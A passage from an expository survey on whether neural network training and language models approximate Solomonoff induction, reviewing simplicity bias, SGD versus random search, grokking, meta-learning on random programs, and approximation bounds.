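| w₁² + w₂² | At one point | 0.8% | 0.008% | 1 |
| w₁² | Along a line | 10% | 1% | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂)² | Along two lines that cross | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 |

In the second row, w₂ has no effect. The third row could describe a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always zero. Setting either weight to zero gives the correct output, so the solutions form two lines that cross where both weights are zero. The crossing adds a further factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. Such crossings are the "singular" points that the theory is named after. Ordinary statistical theory assumes that the loss looks like the first row near its minimum.

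The learning coefficient λ also determines how much a Bayesian loses by not knowing the parameters. With n examples, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n are hard to detect, so the share of parameter settings that are hard to distinguish from the best is about n^(−λ). The regret against the best setting is then roughly λ log₂ n bits. An ordinary parameter contributes 1/2 to λ, which is why each leaf in context tree weighting added about ½ log₂ n bits. If a network had a million parameters, all of them ordinary, its regret after a million examples would be about 10 million bits. With the same number of parameters but a λ of 1,000, the regret would be about 20,000 bits.

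The learning coefficient is also partly linked to program length. Participants in the discussion with Bushnaq cite work by Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge on noisy Turing machines, where the coefficient is, in a certain sense, a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A function with a short program therefore has a small coefficient, though a small coefficient doesn't guarantee a short program. Vaintrob thinks singular learning theory mainly adds detail about the shape of the prior. It describes where a Bayesian's posterior concentrates as data accumulate, but not how SGD gets there.

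The regions around different minima can differ enormously in volume in a large network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that if one minimum is twice as wide as another in each of N directions, its region has 2ᴺ times the volume. The paper cites experiments in which networks deliberately given data with wrong labels reached minima that generalised very badly and had significantly smaller volumes than those from normal training. It also notes that there may be even flatter minima that gradient descent doesn't find. Many small regions can together have more volume than one large region, so the width of a single minimum does not determine how likely a function is.

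### Random networks on Boolean functions

The best-known direct test for a bias towards simple functions uses functions small enough to write out in full. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues studied functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The network had ten layers of 40 units, according to a reviewer's summary in the *Peer Review File*.

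Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters at random and recorded which function each network computed. Some functions appeared far more often than others. If all functions had been equally likely, they would almost never have seen the same one twice. They estimated each function's complexity with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated parts with references to earlier ones. As Sterkenburg describes the result, the probability of a function f followed 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is its estimated complexity in bits, so the probability halved with each extra bit, as Solomonoff's weights do. The pattern did not depend much on how they drew the parameters, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

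Mingard and colleagues also changed the bias by putting the networks into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that this weakened the preference for simple functions and made the networks generalise worse. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because it shows that changing the prior affects performance on new inputs.

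Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *Nature Communications*. The experiments support the claim that random parameters favour simple functions, at least for small networks of this type. They do not show that this holds for language models, which have far too many possible functions to sample this way.

### Whether SGD follows the prior

Even if simple functions take up most of the parameter space, SGD might rarely find them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities for several standard networks and data sets:

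- P_SGD(f | S) is the chance that SGD ends at function f after fitting every example in the training set S.
- P_B(f | S) is the chance of getting f by drawing parameters at random and keeping only settings that fit every example in S.

Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability that SGD finds a given function by training networks many times and counting how often each function resulted. This probability correlated strongly with the function's Bayesian probability. A tiny fraction of functions had most of the Bayesian probability, and SGD usually found functions from the same small group. They concluded that SGD behaves "to first order" like a Bayesian sampler and is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias.

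Two sets of probabilities can correlate strongly and still differ greatly. If they range from one in ten to one in ten billion, they can look very similar on a logarithmic scale even when SGD finds one function five times too often and another five times too rarely. Counting also gives little information about functions too rare to appear in the sample. Mingard and colleagues treated the remaining differences between optimisers as second-order effects worth studying. Pakman and colleagues add that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, that do not apply directly to the networks people use.

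### Random search against gradient descent

A more demanding test is whether random search generalises as well as SGD. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) explains that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the Bayesian-sampler claim, because engineers usually draw a network's starting weights from a uniform or Gaussian distribution.

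Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check did about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks. In 2024, Peleg and Hein argued that the way Chiang and colleagues set the initial weights and scaled the loss had affected the comparison. In their own experiments, guess and check generalised worse than SGD, but they used at most 32 training examples and only two classes, because guess and check takes too long on anything larger.

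Two studies from 2026 used methods from physics to get past this limit. Yang and colleagues simulated the parameters as moving particles and estimated the volume of parameter space at each level of performance. In many of their models, the most common networks with a low training loss generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

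Pakman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the amount of training data. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their basic network had 75,958 such weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Start with equal estimates for all combinations, and flip a few weights at random.
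2. Accept the change if the new combination is rarer according to the current estimates. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the old combination's estimated count divided by the new one's.
3. Increase the estimate for the combination the network now has.
4. Once the walk is visiting all combinations about equally often, use smaller increases and continue.

The walk tends to move away from any combination it has visited too often, so the visits become even only when the estimates have the right proportions. The slowest case took 645 hours.

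The table shows results for the basic network on two datasets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes. The column for random settings gives the most common test accuracy among networks that classified every training image correctly.

| Data set | Training images | Random settings | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
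| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

A learner with no preference among functions that fit the data would be right 10% of the time, the same as guessing the class. Even with 30 images, the random settings did much better than that, so the architecture supplies a useful bias. Gradient descent did better still, so it must add something that volume doesn't explain.

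Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier results. They made twelve comparisons, covering three networks, two data sets and two training methods. The advantage shrank in all twelve between 30 and 300 images, but grew in four of them between 300 and 600.

The trend also depends on how we measure the gap. On MNIST with 30 images, the basic network with random settings made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by gradient descent on all images at once. With 600 images, it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The experiments therefore do not yet show that random search catches up with gradient descent, and 600 images is only 1% of the full MNIST training set. Ebtekar and colleagues cite this study as evidence that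 random search generalises well, which is true compared with guessing but not with gradient descent.

### A case where gradient descent is necessary

Theory gives a clearer answer for a much simpler system. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of recovering a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. In the experiments, the matrix had 25 entries and rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row. The learner saw 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Many matrices fit these measurements, so the learner needs a preference for low rank to find the right one. The "network" is a product of several matrices of adjustable weights, and its width is the size of the inner matrices.

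Guess and check provably gets worse as the network gets wider. In a very wide network, random weights produce a matrix whose entries are nearly independent Gaussian numbers, so the parts that the measurements cover give almost no information about the rest. In the limit of infinite width, weights that fit the data do no better on the rest of the matrix than weights drawn without looking at the data. For Gaussian weights, this gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from a small random start succeeds in one such case, with two layers and suitable measurements.

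Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so a deep network strongly favours the right kind of answer. With d layers, the chance that guess and check fits the data but generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d.

The width theorem helps explain why the earlier count of switched-off units does not apply to every network. In that example, an outgoing weight had a one in sixteen chance of being exactly zero. A continuous weight has no chance of being exactly zero, and a very wide network adds up small contributions from all its units. Whether volume favours simple functions therefore depends on the network's width, its depth and the distribution of its weights.

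Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the width theorem doesn't cover ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, and that it assumes a fixed threshold for how closely a setting must fit the data. They also acknowledge that the depth theorem requires a hidden matrix of rank one and rescales the weights so that their product keeps the same size. But a single case is enough to show that gradient descent can find good solutions that random search would miss, which contradicts the strongest form of the volume hypothesis.

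### What a local search can reach

SGD can also fail where a Bayesian succeeds, which was Hänni and Vaintrob's main objection to Bushnaq. Hänni pointed out that wheels are a simple idea, yet evolution has difficulty producing them. He expected SGD to have the same difficulty with most mathematical concepts. His example from machine learning was hidden parity rules, which have short descriptions but which ordinary gradient training doesn't find.

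Vaintrob argued more generally that training favours efficient solutions only among those it can reach by changing the network's current one. A solution therefore needs a "learning story", his term for a series of steps from a typical starting point to the finished algorithm, each improving on the last. He thought that the solution a true Bayesian prior would favour is not learnable in any interesting real-world case. SGD instead tends to find solutions made of more separate parts, because it can build them gradually.

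Bushnaq agreed that reachability matters a great deal to what networks learn, and described his slides as a simplified first story. But he thought local steps could still lead to distant results. Someone designing a car might first think about wheels in an imaginary world without engines, then return to the original problem with a new starting point. Each thought could be a small step from the last, even if the final design is far from the first attempt. On this view, a learner can acquire rules for choosing what to think about next, starting with crude ones and improving them the same way it improves everything else.

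This helps explain how trained systems can do things that their training process cannot do directly, but it does not restore the match between SGD and Bayesian sampling. If the order of the problems affects which functions a network can reach, predicting the result requires knowing the training path as well as the volume.

Hänni suggested that the analogy with Solomonoff induction might still be close for one kind of network, which Vaintrob and others were studying. These networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, as in addition on a clock face. It seemed plausible that such a network contained many small circuits and added up their outputs. Each circuit would do a simplified version of the calculation and be only slightly better than chance. If 101 independent circuits each chose correctly between two answers 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98%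 of the time.

Solomonoff's predictor likewise combines many programs instead of choosing one. In Hänni's analogy, training selects the circuits, much as Bayes' rule eliminates programs that have made mistakes. He added that real circuits are probably not independent, because training favours circuits that make up for each other's weaknesses. The analogy also lacks a formula for how much influence each circuit gets, whereas Bayes' rule provides one for programs.

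### Algorithms inside trained networks

Another approach is to look inside trained networks for something like a program. Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms made of reusable parts. Furman says that many researchers already hold some version of this idea.

His clearest example is a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and training might use 30% of them. The network soon answers all the training pairs correctly but does no better than chance on the others. If training continues, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps, an effect called grokking.

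By the time the network generalises, it has learned to represent each number as a position on a circle. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, using standard formulas for sines and cosines. It then compares the result with every possible answer by combining waves of several frequencies, which all peak together at the right answer and partly cancel at the wrong ones. Researchers can find each step in the weights and check it by removing parts of the network.

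Storing 30% of the answers separately would take about 26,000 bits, since each is one of 113 numbers. The circular method needs much less information and works for every pair. Both solutions fit the training data almost equally well, so the data alone cannot explain why the network switched.

Furman also describes circuits in InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. One unit responds to dogs' heads, and its strongest inputs come from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network reuses simple parts, such as edge detectors, to recognise many different objects, much as a program calls the same subroutines repeatedly.

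These examples show that gradient training can find compact algorithms, but not that it usually does. Furman says they don't establish a consistent bias towards simplicity or explain why gradient descent would find such solutions efficiently. Researchers also choose which circuits to study, and they can recognise an orderly algorithm more easily than a disorderly one.

Grokking is even some evidence that networks do not closely match the ideal. A predictor that strongly favoured short programs would prefer the circular method as soon as the data supported it, but the network first spends a long time with a memorised solution that fits only the training pairs. This order suggests that the memorised solution is easier to reach from a random start than the circular method. If so, Vaintrob's objection applies to Furman's best example too.

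### Whether the bias is the universal one

Sterkenburg accepts that Mingard and colleagues may have found an important bias, but denies that the resemblance to Solomonoff induction explains it. Their measurements show that a certain kind of network favours functions that compress well under a certain type of compression. He considers it unhelpful, perhaps meaningless, to call this an approximation to "the" universal prior. This extends his objection to calling practical methods approximations, which is that for every computable predictor there is some method of description that fits it.

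The Lempel–Ziv measure, for example, detects repeated passages but would find almost nothing to shorten in a million binary digits of π, which a short program can produce. The small size of the functions is also a problem. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the choice of universal machine matters so much for strings of a fixed length that some machine would have matched any bias Mingard and colleagues found on 128-bit functions. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether the bias was the universal one.

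Sterkenburg would again ask what kinds of data suit the bias, and an engineer who knew the answer could predict where a network would fail. But his argument does not rule out a useful link between the bias and program length. A theorem that related the prior of a whole family of networks to program length, with an error that stayed small as the networks grew, would be a much stronger result than showing that some description method fits.

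Hänni identified two missing steps in proving any such theorem. The first is to show that choosing uniformly among Boolean circuits up to a certain size is like preferring small circuits. The padding argument proves this for programs, but he did not know of a proof for circuits and thought the claim might fail without a careful setup. The second is to connect random network parameters to random circuits.

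He preferred circuits to programs as the standard of comparison because a network is much like a circuit. A short program can run for a very long time, so a circuit that computes the same function may need to be enormous. An ordinary network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers therefore cannot give much weight to some functions that have short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that memory and repeated steps remove this limit in principle, and that transformers come closer to having both when they write out intermediate reasoning.

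Hänni also doubted that Bayesian neural networks always have a good bias. His rough calculations suggested that, for networks learning Boolean functions in the limit of infinite width, averaging over the parameters amounts to fitting a weighted sum of parity functions. This is more like fitting a polynomial than looking for a small circuit. He suspected that these networks do badly because they cannot learn useful intermediate quantities. He warned that the calculation might be wrong, but it is consistent with the theorem of Alexander and colleagues, in which extreme width removes the useful bias.

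Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful than Sterkenburg, and see Solomonoff induction as a baseline for measuring where real systems fall short. They reject one popular explanation of deep learning, that networks can approximate any function, because histograms can too. An explanation has to account for why networks favour the functions they do. But Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias in parameter space extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training.

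Another possible source of simplicity does not depend on volume. In 2026, Arthur Jacot studied ResNets, networks whose layers each add a correction to their input. He showed that, under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a ResNet's parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. If training kept that measure small, it would favour small circuits directly, but nobody yet knows whether practical optimisers keep it small.

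## Training networks to imitate the ideal predictor

Even if SGD works nothing like Bayes' rule, it might still produce a network that predicts as a Bayesian would. In a form of meta-learning, researchers can train a network on sequences from many different sources, then fix its parameters and show it a sequence from an unnamed source. The network then has to adapt by in-context learning, using only the symbols it has seen so far in that sequence.

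### Why the lowest log loss gives the mixture

Suppose each training sequence is the result of two random choices. The first picks a task, meaning a hypothesis ν, with probability w_ν, and the second draws a string x of n symbols from ν. The network sees x but not ν. Over many such draws, x turns up with probability

ξ(x) = the sum over ν of w_ν ν(x),

which is the Bayesian mixture with prior weights w_ν. The average log loss of a predictor ρ is therefore

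L(ρ) = the sum over x of ξ(x) × [−log₂ ρ(x)].

Adding and subtracting log₂ ξ(x) inside the sum splits this into two parts:

L(ρ) = (average log loss of ξ) + KL(ξ‖ρ).

The first part does not depend on ρ. The second is never negative and is zero only when ρ equals ξ. The predictor with the lowest average loss is therefore the mixture ξ, whose prediction for each symbol is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out this result for neural networks in 2019.

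In the switching example, a network can learn to imitate the ideal predictor without anyone applying Bayes' rule. Each training sequence has its own q, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each symbol differs from the last with probability q. Of the sequences that begin with 0101, four-fifths continue with a 0, the same fraction Laplace's formula gives. A network that assigns this 0 a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8 loses an extra 0.064 bits on average at that point, so training pushes the estimate toward 0.8.

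For strings this short, a table of counts would be enough. But there are 2²⁵⁶ binary strings of length 256, so a network trained on them will almost never see the same one twice unless the source is very simple. It has to learn a general rule, and the derivation does not guarantee that the network can represent the right one or that SGD will find it.

The derivation also does not identify a unique set of tasks. The mixture ξ is the distribution of the training data, and the same distribution can usually be divided into tasks in several ways. For example, four tosses of a fair coin have the same distribution as an equal mixture of 16 tasks that each print a different string of four results. A low loss means that the network matches the distribution, however it is divided into tasks.

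### Data from random programs

To learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor, a network should be trained on the outputs of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). Sampling from Solomonoff's distribution exactly is impossible because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever, and some outputs never end, so they limited program length, running time and output length. The resulting distribution is computable and approaches Solomonoff's as the limits grow.

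The programs used a minimal language with seven instructions, which move a pointer along a memory tape, change the number under it, loop, or print. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The study compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network: a basic one, one with an added memory stack, one with an added memory tape, and LSTMs, which have gates that control what they remember. Each type came in three sizes, and each network trained on 64 million sequences.

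They also trained networks on random context trees that look back up to 24 symbols, and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. Success is easier to judge on these two sources.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result on sequences of the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Random context trees | The exact mixture, from context tree weighting | The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
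| 15 algorithmic tasks | The true source | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | An upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss | Every type of network beat the bound, and larger networks did better |

The result for context trees is the strongest, because context tree weighting calculates the ideal predictions exactly. In the example Grau-Moya and colleagues show, the transformer's predictions almost match the exact ones. However, most of the trees were small. Trees split at each point with probability 1/2, so half of them never split and about 70% looked back at most two symbols. The networks had more trouble when the prediction depended on a medium-length context, and very long contexts were too rare to test reliably.

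The result for random programs is weaker evidence of how close the networks came to the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues could not compute Solomonoff's predictor, so they used an upper bound on its loss, which was the length of the program that had produced each sequence after removing instructions that had no effect. Each instruction is one of seven and takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits to specify, so a 20-instruction program gives a bound of about 56 bits. Solomonoff's predictor adds up the weights of all programs that print the sequence, so its loss may be far below the bound, and a network can beat the bound while still being far from the ideal. As the theory would suggest, the networks did worse on sequences from longer programs.

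Networks trained on random programs also transferred some of what they had learned. The transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs gained the most on the context trees. Both gains are relative to an easy baseline, a predictor that gives every symbol equal probability.

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions got worse rapidly after symbol 256, and their errors were often ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. Solomonoff's error bound applies to sequences of any length, but the training loss covers only the first 256 symbols, so two networks with equal training loss can behave quite differently after that.

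Only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything irregular. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a simple model to write programs more like those, which raised their share from 0.02% to 2.5%, but they had not yet retrained the networks on the new data. They proved that changing the sampling in this way keeps the predictor universal if every possible beginning of a program has a nonzero probability, any particular endless program has probability zero, and a computer can calculate the probabilities. This agrees with Sterkenburg's point that generating programs with a biased coin would give the same family of universal predictors. But the two ways of sampling would produce very different training sets at any realistic size.

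### Random networks as a source of data

A neural network, like a program, can turn noise into patterns. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passes random characters through a neural network with random weights, then passes the output through another, and so on. Computation can add structure to random data, though it cannot add information. For instance, a character that is common near the start of the output is likely to be common later, as in most real data.

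Bloem's theory explains why repeated passes help. With some probability p, a random network copies its input, so another pass leaves every string with at least p times its previous probability. A random LSTM also has some positive probability of carrying out one step of a universal machine. After n + 2 passes, the data therefore include everything the machine can print in n steps. But the share of the data guaranteed to these outputs shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Even if one random LSTM in a million performed the right step, 50 steps would add about 1,000 bits to the regret bound.

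Bloem started with a buffer of constant sequences and pure noise. In each round, he used a new random LSTM to transform some of these sequences and put the results back, so the buffer came to hold the output of many different chains of networks. He trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long. He then compared it, without further training, with a Markov model on real data. The Markov model predicts each character from how often each possible character has followed the last few. It used the same context as the transformer, and Bloem chose its best settings for each data set.

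The transformer did substantially better than the Markov model on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript code and the source code of Linux, although its training data contained no human text. Larger transformers did better still. But on most of the artificial data sets, the transformer did worse than the Markov model. One of these data sets was a series of blocks, each made of six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse. A short program can describe this sequence, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of half a bit per symbol on it. Bloem acknowledges that a truly universal model should have no trouble with such a task, and that calling the method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

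Bloem also trained one of the transformers further on Wikipedia or Linux code. It reached about the same final loss as a network that started from random weights, but needed about a million fewer sequences. That count excludes the 20 million artificial sequences the transformer had already seen, so this approach reduces total training only if many later tasks reuse the same network.

Random LSTMs also produced better training data than the random programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues. Bloem suggests two reasons. Graphics processors run LSTMs faster, so LSTMs do more computation in the same time, and their inductive bias may suit natural language better. If the second reason is right, the generator's particular bias matters more at this scale than whether the generator is universal in the limit.

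### Searching for better generators

In 2026, researchers began to automate the design of the generator. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let a generator search among programs that run on a small universal machine, similar to the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used. Each program can read random input, so one program can produce a distribution of sequences. A learner trains on the outputs without seeing the programs. Every string of instructions is a valid program, so the search never produces one with a syntax error.

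In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) have a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the training data. To score each version, they train a transformer on its output, then on the real task, and measure the transformer's performance there. Training a new network for every version would take a lot of compute, so they keep one network throughout the search and train it on the output of each version the search accepts. On four language and code data sets, the best programs led to lower loss than hand-designed generators, random changes to the program, or the language model's first attempt. Networks trained on the best programs' output needed 9–33% fewer training steps on the real task to match those trained on the output of hand-designed generators.

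A program found for one kind of data also helped with others, so it had captured something fairly general. But this is weaker evidence for a universal prior than Bloem's result, because information about the tasks can enter the generator through the language model that rewrites the programs, which has learned from human text, and through the scores, which come from the tasks themselves.

### What a small average error can hide

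No network reaches the minimum loss exactly. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask what happens to the guarantees when a network ρ's total loss over a whole sequence is, on average, within η bits of the mixture ξ's, so that KL(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η.

On average over tasks, almost nothing happens. The extra log loss from using ρ instead of ξ, averaged with the prior weights, is

the sum over ν and x of w_ν ν(x) log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)) = KL(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η.

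For a single task μ with a small prior weight w, the result is very different. The task contributes only a fraction w of the average, so the network could lose about η/w bits on it without raising the average by more than η. This is not quite a proof, because the network may also do better than the mixture on other tasks. Li and Teng show that its expected extra log loss against μ itself is nevertheless at most

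1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For the exact mixture, the limit is log₂(1/w). If w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the ideal predictor loses at most 20 bits. If η is 0.001, the penalty η/w adds about 1,049 bits. An error far too small to notice in the average can therefore raise the guaranteed limit for one task from 20 bits to about 1,069.

The penalty really can be this large. Li and Teng prove it by constructing a network that fails only after a rare prefix, meaning a rare opening string:

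1. Choose a task that always prints the same binary sequence, and an opening part of that sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability q.
2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except at the next N positions of the sequence after this opening.
3. At those N positions, give 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each.

The opening occurs with probability q, and replacing a prediction with 1/2 adds at most one bit of loss, so each change adds at most q bits to the average loss. N changes add at most qN bits, so N can be as large as η/q without the total exceeding η. On the chosen task, however, the opening always occurs, and the network then guesses at random N times.

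For example, suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely tasks, and each task's sequence is its own 20-bit code followed by a fixed pattern. The ideal predictor loses 20 bits on the code and nothing afterwards, because the code identifies the task. Suppose a network has learned every pattern but one, and guesses for 1,048 symbols after that task's code. Its average loss is less than 0.001 bits above the ideal, but on that task it loses 1,068 bits instead of 20. A randomly drawn test sequence would come from that task about once in a million draws.

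In Solomonoff's mixture, a task μ has weight about 2^(−K(μ)), so the penalty can grow like η × 2^(K(μ)). Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many tasks, some network within η of the mixture has an error this large. They mainly measure error by squared differences between probabilities, but the bounds for single tasks also hold for log loss, up to constant factors. They say they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, then checked and revised them. The average result and the rare-prefix argument are short enough to check by hand.

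These theorems help explain how a model can have excellent average scores and still fail badly on unusual tasks. They do not imply that a trained network will fail in this way, since the errors in the construction are deliberate. But a practical network's η may be much larger than 0.001. If its loss is 0.01 bits per symbol above the ideal over 256 symbols, η is 2.56 bits. For a task of weight 2⁻²⁰, η/w is 2.7 million bits, which is too large to guarantee anything about a sequence of 256 symbols.

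Giving rare tasks a larger share of the training data restores the guarantee. Li and Teng show that if a group of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, its average extra error is at most of order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ. With λ = 1% and η = 0.001, the two terms add up to about 6.7 bits, however rare the tasks were originally, assuming that the network comes equally close to the new mixture. This result gives engineers a reason to add artificial data for important tasks that ordinary data rarely cover.

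The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximation than for the ideal. Suppose switching machines changes the length of programs by at most c bits, a constant that theorists usually ignore. For an approximate predictor, the bound on the average extra error contains a term of order 4^c × η. If c is 10, 4^c is about a million, so even with η = 0.001 the bound again allows a penalty of roughly 1,000 bits, this time on average.

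### Learning the prior from a data set

Grau-Moya and colleagues fixed the prior by choosing how to generate programs. Engineers who train a language model do not know the prior behind their data, so the model has to learn it from a large collection of separate documents. Solomonoff's theory describes prediction within one sequence, so it has no obvious equivalent of training.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proposes an ideal predictor for a collection of separate documents. It gives a prior weight to every universal machine, each of which has its own Solomonoff prior over documents, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each document. If two machines start with equal weight and one makes each document eight times as probable as the other does, the odds in its favor are over a billion to one after ten documents. The order of the documents doesn't affect the result.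 Joining them into a single sequence would introduce an order that might mean nothing, or might add misleading patterns if, for example, someone had sorted them.

The complexity of the source that generates the documents bounds the total excess error over a data set, so the average excess error per document approaches zero as the data set grows. Young also proves that these hierarchical predictors are the same class as ordinary Solomonoff predictors, which means that training on documents amounts to switching to a universal machine better suited to those documents. This gives an ideal for training as well as for in-context learning, but it is as incomputable as ordinary Solomonoff prediction, and Young does not show that SGD comes close to it.

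### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

A stronger claim is that ordinary language models already imitate the ideal predictor. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) say they have proved that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that predicting the next token approximates Solomonoff induction.

Their proof turns a language model into a collection of programs. A program that prints a text x can contain the model, a compressed version of x and a random seed for generating whatever follows. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed version. M̄(x) is the sum of these programs' weights over all seeds. Solomonoff's M(x) is the sum of the weights of all programs that print x, so M̄(x) cannot exceed M(x). Lower loss makes the programs shorter, which increases their weights and brings M̄ closer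 to M.

This much is correct, but the same construction works for any computable predictor, including a bad one. Wan and Mei also build the model's parameters into the universal machine, so they don't count the bits needed to describe the model. Any predictor can be made to look simple this way, by designing the machine for it. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the description left out is 16 billion bits long.

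The second claim requires the ratio of two values of M̄ to be close to the ratio of the corresponding values of M, since a prediction is a ratio. Wan and Mei assume this approximation and give no bound on its error. In their own calculation, the compressed text uses about two bits more per token than the model's log loss, so after 1,000 tokens M̄ is about 2,000 bits worse than the model's own probability for the text. The extra bits cancel when Wan and Mei rescale the predictions to sum to 1. M̄ then gives roughly the same predictions as the language model, as expected because they built M̄ from it, but this agreement is not evidence that either matches Solomonoff's predictor.

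Wan and Mei also report an experiment on classifying text, such as spam messages and news stories. A language model's answers improved more when it was given examples on which it had been less confident, especially for smaller models. The finding may be useful, but many theories of learning would suggest that unfamiliar examples are more informative. The experiment does not measure how close the model is to the ideal predictor.

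Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in language models could be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues also think that leading AI systems roughly approximate the ideal predictor, but call the evidence preliminary. The derivation from log loss supports a more modest claim, that a well-trained language model approximates the mixture behind its own training text.

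Tests of in-context learning support part of this. The experiment with context trees shows that a transformer trained on data from a Bayesian mixture can learn to make nearly the same predictions as the exact mixture. No comparable test exists for Solomonoff's predictor, because nobody can compute its exact predictions. Networks trained specifically on random computation also failed clearly on longer sequences in one study and on reversed strings in the other. A language model that does well on many patterns in its context has a broad prior, but that prior need not be close to Solomonoff's.

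### Reaching the minimum

The derivation shows which predictor has the lowest loss, but not why SGD should get near it. SGD cannot get near it for the pseudorandom functions described earlier. Suppose each training sequence lists 1,000 outputs of a secure pseudorandom function with a new random 128-bit key. The ideal mixture loses at most 128 bits on such a sequence, while a network of practical size can do no better than chance and loses about 1,000 bits. The network's η is therefore at least about 870 bits, even though a short program describes the source.

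Networks come close to the minimum on context trees, so something about those tasks, the architecture and SGD must make the right predictor easy to find. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove their result by assuming that training finds it, which they call unrealistic. They also assume unlimited data. With a finite data set, many predictors fit equally well, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias. They hope that the bias of untrained networks toward simple functions will help, but this makes the second route depend on the same unsettled question as the first.

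### Why human text might resemble a universal prior

Low loss also does not explain why text should weight sources as Solomonoff's prior does. If a computer can generate text with the right statistics, Solomonoff's mixture includes that source and predicts text well in the long run. But a language model shares Solomonoff's guarantee only if its training text gives a reasonably large weight to every source with a short program. People write about what interests them and have no reason to write out the results of most short programs.

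Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, because human text covers the tasks people want done, and a universal machine may give those tasks very little weight. Bloem found that further training on Wikipedia or Linux code also improved predictions on other data sets, and suggests that the variety of structure in such data makes it something like an approximation to the universal distribution. But variety alone could produce this improvement, and several of the other data sets were also text or code.
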